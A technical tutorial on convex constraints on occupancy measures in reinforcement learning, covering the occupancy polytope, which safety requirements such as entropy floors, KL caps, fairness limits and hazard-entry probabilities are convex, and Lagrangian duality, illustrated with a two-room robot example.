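# Convex constraints on occupancy measures in reinforcement learning

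## Occupancy measures and the step from linear to convex constraints

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward often leaves out something its designers care about. For example, a delivery robot should be quick, but it should also keep away from the stairwell. The usual remedy is to add a second signal, called a cost, and limit its expected total. Constrained reinforcement learning studies this problem. Its theory is well developed, largely because the expected total cost is a linear function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there.

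Some requirements on visit frequencies can't be expressed by adding up a fixed penalty per step. For example, a designer may want the robot to spread its time over the whole building, or to stay close to the behaviour of an older controller that people already trust. Under the usual measures of spread and closeness, these conditions are convex, meaning that if two patterns of visits satisfy one of them, so does any weighted average of the two. This is enough to preserve much of the linear theory.

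### States, policies and shares of time

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution ρ over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking that action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities at every step, and a deterministic one always picks the same action in the same state.

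As an example, a robot can be in one of two rooms, L or R. It starts in L, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. Both actions always succeed. Each step in L earns a reward of 1, and each step in R earns 0.

The occupancy measure d of a policy is the expected share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. In the long-run version every step counts equally:

d(s, a) = lim (1/T) Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over the first T steps as T grows.

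The discounted version uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to give early steps more weight:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the discounted d is also a probability distribution. d(s, a) is the probability of finding the agent at (s, a) at a random time t drawn according to these weights, which make later times less likely. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps account for about 63% of the weight.

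The expected reward, averaged with the same weights, equals Σ r(s, a) d(s, a). Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove this for both versions in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. The sum has no time index and depends on the policy only through d, so two policies with the same d earn the same expected reward under any reward function.

### The occupancy polytope

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is an occupancy measure, because the agent can't be in a room without having got there somehow. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact condition for the discounted case by splitting off the first step. At time 0 the agent is in s with probability ρ(s). At any later time it is in s because it was in some s′ one step earlier, took some action a′ and landed in s. Write d(s) for the total of d(s, a) over actions. Summing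 over time with the discount weights then gives one flow equation per state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). In the long-run version the start washes out of the equation:

d(s) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

These equations, together with d ≥ 0 and the requirement that the entries of d sum to 1 (which the discounted equations already imply), define the occupancy polytope K. A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, like a triangle or a cube.

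For the robot, the long-run equations reduce to d(L, move) = d(R, move), so it must leave L as often as it leaves R. Suppose it moves with probability 0.1 when it is in L and 0.4 when it is in R. If x is its share of time in L, then 0.1x = 0.4(1 − x), so x = 0.8. The four entries of d are 0.72 for staying in L, 0.08 for leaving L, 0.12 for staying in R and 0.08 for leaving R.

Going back from d to a policy takes one division:

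π(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s).

Where d(s) is zero, any choice of action will do. For the robot, 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 and 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, as expected. In the discounted case, this works even when d came from a policy with memory. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses the classical result that the stationary policy recovered this way has exactly the same d as the original, so an agent whose objective depends only on d gains nothing by remembering its past.

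K is convex because its definition contains only linear equations and the condition d ≥ 0. If two vectors satisfy these conditions, so does every weighted average of the two. Each such average is also the occupancy measure of some policy, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*.

That policy is generally not the one that averages the action probabilities. Suppose one robot follows the policy above, with an L-share of 0.8, and another switches rooms at every step, with an L-share of 0.5. Averaging their action probabilities gives a robot that leaves L with probability 0.55 and R with probability 0.7, and has an L-share of 0.56. Averaging their occupancy measures gives an L-share of 0.65, and the recovery formula gives the corresponding policy, which leaves L with probability about 0.45 and R with probability about 0.83. So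 even the plain reward, which is linear in d, is not concave in the policy, because halfway between the two policies it falls below the average of their rewards. Hazan and colleagues show with a six-state example that entropy is not concave in the policy either. A problem has *hidden convexity* if it looks non-convex in one set of variables but becomes convex after a change to another. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the MDP as an example.

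### From a linear program to a convex one

With K in hand, the classical constrained problem takes one line. Let c(s, a) be the cost of a step and b the limit:

maximize Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) over d in K, subject to Σ c(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ b.

The objective and every condition are linear in d, so this is a linear program, and standard solvers handle it. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, credit this form to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. They then replace the two linear functions by more general ones:

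maximize f(d) over d in K, subject to g(d) ≤ 0,

where f is concave and g is convex. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values there, and concave if it never falls below. Linear functions are both, so the classical problem is a special case. The result is a convex constrained MDP. The set of allowed d is still convex, and any d that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

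Either the objective f or the constraint g can be nonlinear in the occupancy measure d. In one of Ying and colleagues' examples, the agent imitates an expert, so f is minus the distance between d and the expert's occupancy measure, while the safety constraint is an ordinary limit on expected cost. In another, the reward is ordinary and g keeps d within a set distance of a known safe region.

If the transition probabilities are known and there are few state-action pairs, a general-purpose convex solver can solve the problem. The problem is harder when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities by acting, or when there are too many pairs to list. In the second case, a neural network usually represents the policy, and the problem is again non-convex in the network's parameters.

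The generalization grew out of several lines of work that began separately. It took the linear program from constrained MDPs and the goal of matching an expert's behaviour from apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. Hazan and colleagues proposed an objective for an agent with no reward, which is to visit states as evenly as possible. Zahavy and colleagues later put all three into a single framework.

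Terminology has not settled, so a reader searching the literature needs three terms: "concave-utility", "general-utility" and "convex". *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) uses "concave-utility reinforcement learning", which is equivalent to the convex version because maximizing a concave function is the same as minimizing its negative. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), a general-utility MDP allows any function of d, and a convex MDP is the case where that function is convex. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) treats "convex" and "general-utility" as synonyms.

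### The robot with a spread requirement

Left to itself, the two-room robot stays in L forever and earns 1 per step. Now require it to keep some presence in both rooms. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads, and for a share x of time in L it is

h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x),

measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when the robot spends all its time in one room and peaks at ln 2, about 0.693, when it splits its time equally. The requirement is that h(x) be at least 0.5. Entropy is concave, so g(d) = 0.5 − h(x) is convex and the problem has the form above. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses an entropy constraint in the same spirit, to make an agent explore while it gathers data.

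The reward per step is x, so the robot should increase x until the entropy falls to 0.5, which happens at x ≈ 0.8, where h(0.8) = 0.5004. The constraint reduces its reward by a fifth. The robot can achieve this share by leaving L with probability 0.1 and R with probability 0.4, or with any other pair of probabilities in the same 1:4 ratio.

| Policy | Share of time in L (= reward per step) | Entropy (nats) | Meets the limit? |
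|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in L | 1 | 0 | No |
| Move to R and stay there | 0 | 0 | No |
| Switch rooms at every step | 0.5 | 0.693 | Yes |
| Leave L with probability 0.1, R with probability 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.500 | Yes |

The first three rows cover everything a deterministic stationary policy can do starting from L. Only one of them meets the limit, and it earns 0.5, so no deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

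This can't happen with an ordinary reward and no constraint, because a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. The robot's K is a triangle whose corners are the first three rows of the table, and the policy in the last row lies strictly inside it. If a linear reward is highest at a point inside a triangle, it must be constant over the whole triangle, so any reward that makes this policy optimal makes every policy optimal, including the one that never leaves L. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that for some convex problems, no fixed reward function has the same set of optimal occupancy measures.

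Linear constraints can also make it necessary to randomize, because they too can move the optimum away from the corners. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a linear program that computes the best mixture of deterministic stationary policies. With only two rooms, the entropy limit is equivalent to two linear limits, which require spending at least about 20% of the time in each room. The nonlinearity starts to matter with three rooms, because the allowed region then has a curved boundary that no finite list of linear limits reproduces exactly.

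### Mixtures, regret and violation

Many algorithms for this problem produce a sequence of policies, one per round of learning, and their guarantees often apply to that sequence. A *mixture policy* draws one policy from a list at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. Its occupancy measure is the weighted average of the listed policies' occupancy measures, so a mixture policy is the simplest way to reach a point in the middle of K.

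In the two-room example, a mixture of policies can be optimal even though the robot settles in one room for good in every run. Suppose the robot stays in L forever with probability 0.8, and otherwise moves to R and stays there. The expected share of time in L is 0.8 and the entropy of the expected shares is 0.5, so the mixture is optimal. The recovery formula fails here because it returns the policy of staying put in both rooms, and a robot that starts in L and follows this policy never reaches R. According to Santos and colleagues, stationary policies suffice in the discounted case. They also suffice in the long-run case if every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting. Otherwise, an optimal policy may have to change its rule over time. The two-room example fails this condition because the robot can settle in either room, but it also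 has stationary optimal policies.

*Regret* is the gap between the best feasible value of f and the value the agent reaches, summed over the rounds of learning. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap shrinks to zero. Because f is concave, a mixture that gives every round's policy equal weight has a gap no larger than this average, as Lin and colleagues explain.

*Constraint violation* is the amount by which g exceeds zero, but definitions differ on how to measure it over a training run. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) averages the signed violation over all rounds and counts only the part of the average above zero, so rounds that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset rounds that violate it. Suppose the robot spends one round always in L, where g = 0.5, and three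 rounds switching at every step, where g is about −0.193. The average is about −0.02, which counts as no violation, even though the robot ignored the requirement completely for a quarter of its training. If good rounds can't offset bad ones, the average violation is 0.125. Wolf and colleagues object to averages because they allow this offsetting, and instead measure the violation of the final policy their algorithm returns.

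## Which safety requirements are convex in the occupancy measure

If a safety requirement is convex in the occupancy measure, then any mixture of two policies that meet it also meets it. A mixture picks one of the two policies at random for each run, with any fixed probabilities, so its occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs. To prove that a requirement is not convex, it is enough to find two policies that meet it and a mixture of them that doesn't.

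### Caps and floors on visits

The most familiar requirement caps the time an agent spends in a hazardous region H:

Σ d(s, a) ≤ b, summing over the states s in H and all actions a.

This is an ordinary cost limit in which every step inside H has cost 1. A visit floor, which requires d(s) ≥ m for every state s, is also linear and adds one condition per state. It can, for instance, keep a patrol robot from neglecting any room.

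Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set lower and upper limits on the density of every state, which is its expected discounted number of visits. Density leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 a share of 0.1 corresponds to a density of 10. An ordinary cost could cap the visits to any one state, but they point out that a continuous state space would need infinitely many costs.

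Their main experiment routes electric vehicles through Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. Vehicles should rarely run low on energy, and no station should be crowded. These limits conflict because charging for longer gives vehicles more energy but adds to the crowding. To represent a fleet of 2,000 vehicles, Qin and colleagues added up the visits from 2,000 runs of a single vehicle. Their method met both the energy limit and the station limits, while three methods that restrict expected costs met only the energy limit. In other experiments, they limited how long a motor stays hot and how much pesticide a drone sprays on each of five parts of a field. The method doesn't guarantee that the limits hold during training, and they saw occasional violations in the early iterations.

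Work on swarms usually limits where the agents are at each moment. *Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions* (2016) imposes linear limits on the swarm's distribution at every time step and turns them into convex constraints on the transition matrix. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) computes the largest set of starting distributions from which such limits hold forever, and uses an exploring swarm as its example. *Duality between density function and value function* (2019) covers several MDPs that share density limits.

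An occupancy measure can't express a limit on every step, because it averages over time. Suppose a hundred robots start in room L and switch rooms at every step. They spend half their time in each room, but all hundred are together at every step. Adding a clock to the state would solve this, but it multiplies the number of states by the number of steps.

### Spread and closeness

A minimum entropy takes the form

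−Σ d(s, a) ln d(s, a) ≥ h₀.

This floor on entropy is convex, as in the two-room example, but a cap on entropy is not. Two robots that settle in different rooms each have entropy 0, but their even mixture has the maximum entropy, ln 2. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* prints its exploration constraint with the inequality reversed, which would cap entropy instead of setting the floor that exploration needs.

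A policy can satisfy an entropy floor and still leave most states unvisited. In a building with ten rooms, a robot that splits its time equally between two of them has an entropy of 0.693, which satisfies a floor of 0.5. Only a floor above ln 9, about 2.197, guarantees that the robot visits all ten rooms, and the maximum possible entropy is ln 10, about 2.303.

To keep an agent close to a trusted policy with occupancy measure d₀, a designer can cap the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

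Σ d(s, a) ln [d(s, a) / d₀(s, a)] ≤ δ.

Wolf and colleagues use this form to keep an exploring agent near a reference policy. If the trusted robot has an L-share of 0.8 and we compare only the time spent in each room, the divergence is 0.223 nats for L-shares of both 0.5 and 1, so a cap of 0.223 allows any L-share between them. The divergence is infinite if the new policy visits anything that the trusted one never visits. Swapping d and d₀ gives another convex requirement, under which the divergence is infinite if the new policy never visits something that the trusted one does.

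Limits on ordinary distances are also convex. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* considers limits of the form ‖d − d₀‖ ≤ ε. If the distance is the sum or the maximum of the absolute differences, the problem remains a linear program. With the Euclidean distance it becomes a second-order cone program, which standard solvers also handle. Such a limit is useful even when the expert is not especially safe, because the designer's model of the environment may be reliable only near the expert's behaviour.

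The constraint can replace the single trusted policy with a convex set C of acceptable occupancy measures and limit the distance from d to the nearest point of C. This constraint is still convex because if two occupancy measures are each within ε of some point in C, their average is within ε of the average of those two points, which also lies in C. The argument fails if C is not convex.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) have the agent record several measurements at each step and require their expected discounted totals to lie in a convex set. Because these totals are linear in the occupancy measure d, the requirement is convex in d too. In their grid-world example, the agent must keep its path short, rarely hit a rock and visit the squares almost evenly. The earlier methods they compare with could only limit each measurement separately.

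A finite list of linear limits can sometimes do the same job, but the list may be very long. Capping the sum of absolute differences takes one linear limit for every way of giving each entry a plus or a minus sign. With 20 state-action pairs there are about a million ways, although a solver can avoid the list by introducing extra variables. For an entropy floor in three rooms no finite list is exact, and protection against an uncertain cost can also take infinitely many limits. If the true cost c′ could be anything in a set A, *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* requires that

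Σ [c′(s, a) − c(s, a)] d(s, a) ≤ ε for every c′ in A.

Each of these conditions is linear, and together they form one convex requirement.

### Coverage, from the average to the worst case

Since an entropy floor can leave rooms unvisited, a designer who needs every state-action pair covered may want a different measure. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, propose a family of them. Each pair gets a positive weight w(s, a) for how important or difficult it is to cover, and a number k ≥ 1 selects the member of the family:

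U₁(d) = Σ w(s, a) ln d(s, a),

Uₖ(d) = −[1/(k − 1)] Σ w(s, a)ᵏ d(s, a)¹⁻ᵏ for k > 1.

All of these functions are concave, so a lower bound on any of them is a convex constraint, although the paper uses them as objectives. Each function decreases without limit as d(s, a) approaches zero for any pair, so a lower bound forces some visits to every pair. The derivative with respect to d(s, a) is (w/d)ᵏ, which is large when a pair has few visits relative to its weight. A larger k puts more emphasis on the worst-covered pairs.

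With k = 1, maximizing coverage minimizes the KL divergence from the normalized weights to d. With k = 2, it minimizes the average of w/d, weighted by w. If each weight reflects how unpredictable a pair's transitions are, this minimizes the average error in a learned model of the environment. As k goes to infinity, only the largest ratio w/d matters. Capping that ratio at c is the same as requiring d ≥ w/c everywhere, which is a visit floor, so the requirement is linear again in this limit.

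The choice of k can change which of two policies looks better. The table compares two ways of dividing time among three equally important rooms, and lower values are better in every row.

| Measure of poor coverage | 70%, 15%, 15% | 45%, 45%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from equal weights (k = 1) | 0.285 | 0.201 |
| Average of w/d (k = 2) | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| Largest w/d (k → ∞) | 2.22 | 3.33 |

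A large k also makes the problem harder to optimize. When every share is at least m, Gu and colleagues bound how fast the gradient can change by k·wᵏ/mᵏ⁺¹, where w is the largest weight. For w = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the bound is 1,000 at k = 1 and 4 million at k = 4. They prove that their algorithm's error shrinks roughly as t⁻¹ᐟ³ with the number of steps t if the transition probabilities are known, but they report no experiments.

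### Fairness between groups

Consider an agent that decides on loan applications, where the state records which group the applicant belongs to. The approval rate of group A is

Σ d(s, approve) / Σ d(s), with both sums over the states in A.

If the policy doesn't influence who applies, the denominator of each group's approval rate is fixed. The difference between two groups' rates is then linear in d, so a limit on that difference is a linear constraint. A floor on one group's rate is linear even if the denominator varies, because both sides can be multiplied by it. For example, an approval rate of at least 30% means that Σ d(s, approve) ≥ 0.3 Σ d(s), where both sums are over the group's states.

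A limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates is not convex if the policy affects who applies. Suppose that under one policy 90% of applicants come from group A and 10% from group B, and the agent rejects everyone. Under another, 10% come from A and 90% from B, and the agent approves everyone. Each policy approves both groups at the same rate, but an even mixture of the two approves 10% of applicants from A and 90% of those from B. A designer can avoid this problem by requiring both approval rates to fall within a range chosen in advance, such as 45% to 55%. This requirement is linear, but it rules out policies that approve both groups at the same rate outside that range.

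### Variance and difference

A requirement that reward be steady, expressed as a cap on its variance, is not convex in the occupancy measure. In the two-room example, the reward per step is 1 for a share x of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is x(1 − x). A cap of 0.16 allows values of x that are at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Shares of 0.1 and 0.9 both satisfy the cap, with a variance of 0.09, but their even mixture has a share of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which exceeds it.

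In general the variance is Σ r² d − (Σ r d)², a linear term minus a square, so it is concave in d, and a lower bound on it would be a convex constraint. A designer who can specify a target reward t may prefer to put an upper bound on Σ (r − t)² d, which is linear in d. With t = 1 and the same bound of 0.16, the robot has to spend at least 84% of its time in L.

Requiring a policy to differ from an existing one is also non-convex, unlike requiring it to spread its visits, although both sound like calls for variety. Suppose the existing robot switches rooms at every step, so its L-share is 0.5, and the new robot's L-share must differ from that by at least 0.3. The allowed shares are again at most 0.2 or at least 0.8.

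Zahavy and colleagues found this asymmetry in two well-known algorithms. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its visits from an expert's. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") trains several policies, called skills, so that a classifier can tell from the visited states which skill is running. Both algorithms use the same function, the average KL divergence between each skill's occupancy measure and the average over all skills. In GAIL, the two "skills" are the agent and a fixed expert. The function is convex, so GAIL solves a convex problem by minimizing it, whereas DIAYN's problem is not convex because DIAYN maximizes it.

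In the two-room example with two skills, the function reaches its maximum of ln 2 when one skill stays in L and the other in R. Swapping the rooms gives the same value. Halfway between these two solutions, both skills divide their time equally between the rooms, and the function falls to its minimum of 0. The function equals the entropy of the skills' combined visits minus the average entropy of each skill's own visits. The combined entropy is concave, but subtracting the individual entropies makes the function non-concave.

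### The chance of ever entering a hazard

The occupancy measure averages over runs as well as over time, so agents with the same d can pose very different risks. Suppose room R is hazardous. Agent A spends 9 steps in L and 1 in R, then 18 in L and 2 in R, then 27 and 3, and so on. Agent B stays in L forever in 90% of runs, and in the other 10% it moves to R immediately and stays there. A switches rooms less and less often, so the two agents have exactly the same long-run occupancy measure.

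| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of time in R | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of ever entering R | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of spending over half of a run in R | 0% | 10% |
| Average share of time in R in the worst tenth of runs | 10% | 100% |

The last three quantities differ between the agents, so they are not functions of d at all, let alone convex ones.

This example needs an agent with memory and an agent that draws its policy at random. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) considers only stationary policies and proves that two of them have the same discounted occupancy measure exactly when they produce the same distribution over runs. So among stationary policies, the chance of ever entering a hazard is a function of d.

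The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is not a convex function of the occupancy measure. Suppose a building has an east and a west wing, each with a stairwell, and a robot starts in either wing with equal probability and never leaves it. One policy enters only the east stairwell and another enters only the west, so each has a 50% chance of ever entering a stairwell. The average of their occupancy measures includes visits to both stairwells, and the stationary policy that produces this average eventually enters a stairwell in every run. A 60% cap on the probability of entering a stairwell would therefore allow both original policies but not the new one.

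Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can express. Arbitrary functions of d can express exactly the same rankings as arbitrary functions of the distribution over runs. For stationary policies, then, convexity restricts what a convex constrained MDP can express, but reliance on d does not. Arbitrary functions of d can also express goals that no average score over runs can, such as producing a certain run with probability at least 0.5 and being indifferent to anything beyond that. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques.

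### Adding memory to the state

One bit of memory makes the chance of ever entering a hazard linear. The designer adds to the state a bit that starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent enters H. In the long-run version, the expected share of time with the bit at 1 is exactly the chance of ever entering. It is a sum of entries of the new, larger d, so the requirement becomes

Σ d(s, 1, a) ≤ b, summing over all s and a.

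For agents A and B this sum is 1 and 0.1, so the limit now tells them apart.

In the discounted version, the same sum is the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the step of the first entry and runs without an entry count as 0. This is the chance of entering the hazard before the run ends if every step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last, so late entries count for little. Discounting can't give the exact chance of ever entering the hazard. Subramani and colleagues prove that discounted rewards change only slightly when the policy changes slightly, even if the rewards depend on a finite memory of this kind. But the chance of ever entering R jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a stationary robot has any positive probability of leaving L.

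The bit at most doubles the number of states, but tracking ten separate hazards can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the state space. Tracking an accumulated cost generally requires a continuous variable, which according to *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* makes table-based methods effectively intractable. Once the bit is 1, further time in the hazard no longer affects the limit, so a designer would normally keep a cap on that time as well.

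Some requirements don't need the bit. A complete ban on entering H is already linear, because if the discounted share of time in H is zero, the agent has no chance of being there at any step. If a small discounted chance of entry is allowed, a cap on the share of time in H is a conservative substitute. A run that enters H spends at least one step there, so the discounted chance of entry is at most the discounted share of time in H divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, capping the share at 0.1% keeps this chance at or below 10%.

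Tail risk remains difficult even with memory. If the state records the accumulated cost, the chance that the total exceeds a fixed level is linear. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs is not even convex. Suppose one policy costs 10 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise, and another costs 5 in every run. The worst tenth averages 5 under both. In their even mixture, 2.5% of runs cost 10 and half cost 5, so the worst tenth averages 6.25. A way around this is to fix a cut-off z and cap

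z + 10 × (expected amount by which the cost exceeds z).

For any cut-off z, this expression is linear in the enlarged d and never smaller than the average over the worst tenth, so capping it also caps that average. The two are equal at the best z, so a designer can solve the problem for several values of z and keep the best result.

### What a designer must know to set the threshold

Some thresholds come directly from the application, such as the number of places at a charging station. Qin and colleagues see this physical meaning as a main advantage of density limits over cost functions that an engineer has to design and tune. An entropy threshold is harder to interpret, since 0.5 nats is demanding in a building with two rooms and lax in one with ten. The designer can first compute the highest entropy that any policy reaches and set the threshold relative to that. This value may be well below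 the theoretical maximum if the robot has to pass through some rooms to get to others.

A limit on KL divergence or distance requires the trusted policy's occupancy measure, d₀, which usually has to be estimated from recorded runs. If a harmless state-action pair is missing from those runs, its estimated d₀ is zero, and a limit on KL divergence bans the pair.

Sometimes the designer knows neither the costs nor the thresholds but has examples of safe behaviour. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses these examples to infer what else is safe, assuming the true requirement is convex. Every weighted average of safe demonstrations is then also safe, and the set of all these averages is the largest set that the demonstrations alone can guarantee is safe. For example, if two robots with L-shares of 0.6 and 0.8 are safe, every share in between is safe too.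 This inference can fail if the requirement isn't convex. Under the variance cap of 0.16, shares of 0.1 and 0.9 are safe, but their average of 0.5 violates the cap.

The designer's formula for a safety requirement may be wrong. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy against the worst function in a set around the designer's best estimate. The same idea works for constraints, because the pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex. To choose the size of the set, the designer has to know roughly how wrong the estimate could be.

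The threshold also has to be attainable. Wolf and colleagues assume only that some policy meets the limit. Ying and colleagues need a policy that meets it with some slack, ξ, which they use to choose a setting of their algorithm. They say such a policy is often easy to find from prior knowledge of the problem. If no policy meets the limits, the method in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* detects this and returns a policy that violates them as little as possible.

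## Lagrangian and Fenchel duality for convex constraints

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a reward and have no built-in way to respect a limit. Duality gets around this by putting a price μ ≥ 0, the *multiplier*, on breaking the limit. The agent then maximizes the Lagrangian

L(d, μ) = f(d) − μ g(d)

over the whole occupancy polytope K, with no constraint. A violation costs the agent μ g(d), and slack earns it a credit at the same rate.

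Let p* be the best value of the constrained problem, and let D(μ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over K. D is the dual function, and it never falls below p*. To see this, take the best allowed occupancy measure d*. It is one of the candidates in the unconstrained problem, and g(d*) ≤ 0, so

D(μ) ≥ f(d*) − μ g(d*) ≥ f(d*) = p*.

This inequality is called weak duality, and it holds without any convexity assumptions on f and g. Every multiplier μ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the objective value an agent can achieve within the constraint. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound. This problem is always convex because D is a maximum of functions that are linear in μ.

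In the two-room example, the Lagrangian is x − μ(0.5 − h(x)), where x is the share of time in L and h is the entropy. Setting its derivative to zero gives x = 1/(1 + e^(−1/μ)), and substituting this back gives

D(μ) = μ ln(1 + e^(1/μ)) − 0.5μ.

| Price μ | L-share that maximizes the Lagrangian | Entropy at that share | Upper bound D(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.813 |
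| 0.72 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.948 |

The robot violates the entropy constraint if the multiplier μ is too low, and spreads its time more than necessary if μ is too high. The lowest upper bound occurs at μ = 1/ln 4, about 0.72, and equals the highest reward the robot can earn while satisfying the constraint. This equality is called *strong duality*.

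*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimal multiplier as a shadow price, the rate at which the best value improves as the constraint loosens. Lowering the robot's entropy floor from 0.5 to 0.49 should therefore raise its reward by about 0.0072, which matches the actual increase to within rounding.

### Slater's condition and the bound on the multiplier

Strong duality with a finite multiplier follows from convexity and *Slater's condition*, which requires some d̃ in K with g(d̃) ≤ −ξ for a slack ξ > 0. The proof below also assumes that f and g are continuous on K. It varies the limit t in the constraint g(d) ≤ t. Let P(t) be the best value of f under this constraint, so that P(0) = p*.

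The optimal value P(t) is concave in the constraint limit t. Suppose d₁ and d₂ maximize f over K subject to g(d) ≤ t₁ and g(d) ≤ t₂, respectively. For any α between 0 and 1, the average αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂ lies in K because K is convex, and it meets the averaged limit αt₁ + (1 − α)t₂ because g is convex. Its value is at least αP(t₁) + (1 − α)P(t₂) because f is concave, and the optimal value at the averaged limit is at least as high.

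Second, a line of finite slope touches P from above at t = 0. A concave function has such a line at every point inside the range where it is finite, and 0 is inside that range because Slater's condition makes P finite for every t ≥ −ξ. The line's slope, μ*, can't be negative, because loosening the limit never lowers P. Therefore P(t) ≤ p* + μ*t for every t.

Third, this slope is the multiplier. Any d in K satisfies the constraint whose limit is t = g(d), so f(d) ≤ P(g(d)) ≤ p* + μ* g(d). Rearranging gives

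f(d) − μ* g(d) ≤ p* for every d in K.

So D(μ*) ≤ p*, and weak duality gives the opposite inequality. Paternain and colleagues use the same function P to prove strong duality for linear constraints. In the linear case, the average of two solutions has exactly the average value and the average cost, but the proof for the convex case needs only inequalities.

Substituting d̃ into the last inequality gives f(d̃) + μ*ξ ≤ p*, or

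μ* ≤ (p* − f(d̃)) / ξ.

Ying and colleagues prove this bound for every optimal multiplier. With several constraints, the same argument bounds the sum of their multipliers if a single policy satisfies all of them with slack ξ.

A robot that divides its time equally has an entropy of 0.693, so its slack is 0.193. It earns 0.5, so the bound on the multiplier is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.193, or about 1.55, roughly twice the true value. The policy with the most slack doesn't give the tightest bound. A robot with an L-share of 0.7 has less slack, 0.111, but it earns more, which tightens the bound to 0.90.

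The bound contains p*, which the designer doesn't know in advance, but any upper estimate of p* can replace it. The robot can't earn more than 1 per step, so its multiplier is at most 0.5/0.193, or about 2.6. Algorithms that adjust μ during training use a bound like this to keep μ in a fixed interval. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Duality*, suggest finding an upper bound by a simple search if the designer doesn't have one.

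### Why duality survives in terms of policies

A learning algorithm usually adjusts a policy rather than an occupancy measure, and the problem isn't convex in the policy. But K contains exactly the occupancy measures that policies can produce, so maximizing over policies gives the same p* and the same D(μ) as maximizing over K. Strong duality therefore still holds, meaning that p* equals the lowest value of D.

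Strong duality can fail if the agent can't use all policies. Suppose the robot may only use deterministic stationary policies, so its L-share has to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The best allowed policy is to switch rooms at every step, which earns a reward of 0.5 and still satisfies Slater's condition with a slack of 0.193. But the lowest upper bound is now 0.64. It occurs at a multiplier of 0.72, where staying in L and switching at every step both score 0.64 in the Lagrangian, and any other multiplier raises the score of one of them. The difference of 0.14 between the bound and the best reward is a *duality gap*, which appears because the three available points do not form a convex set.

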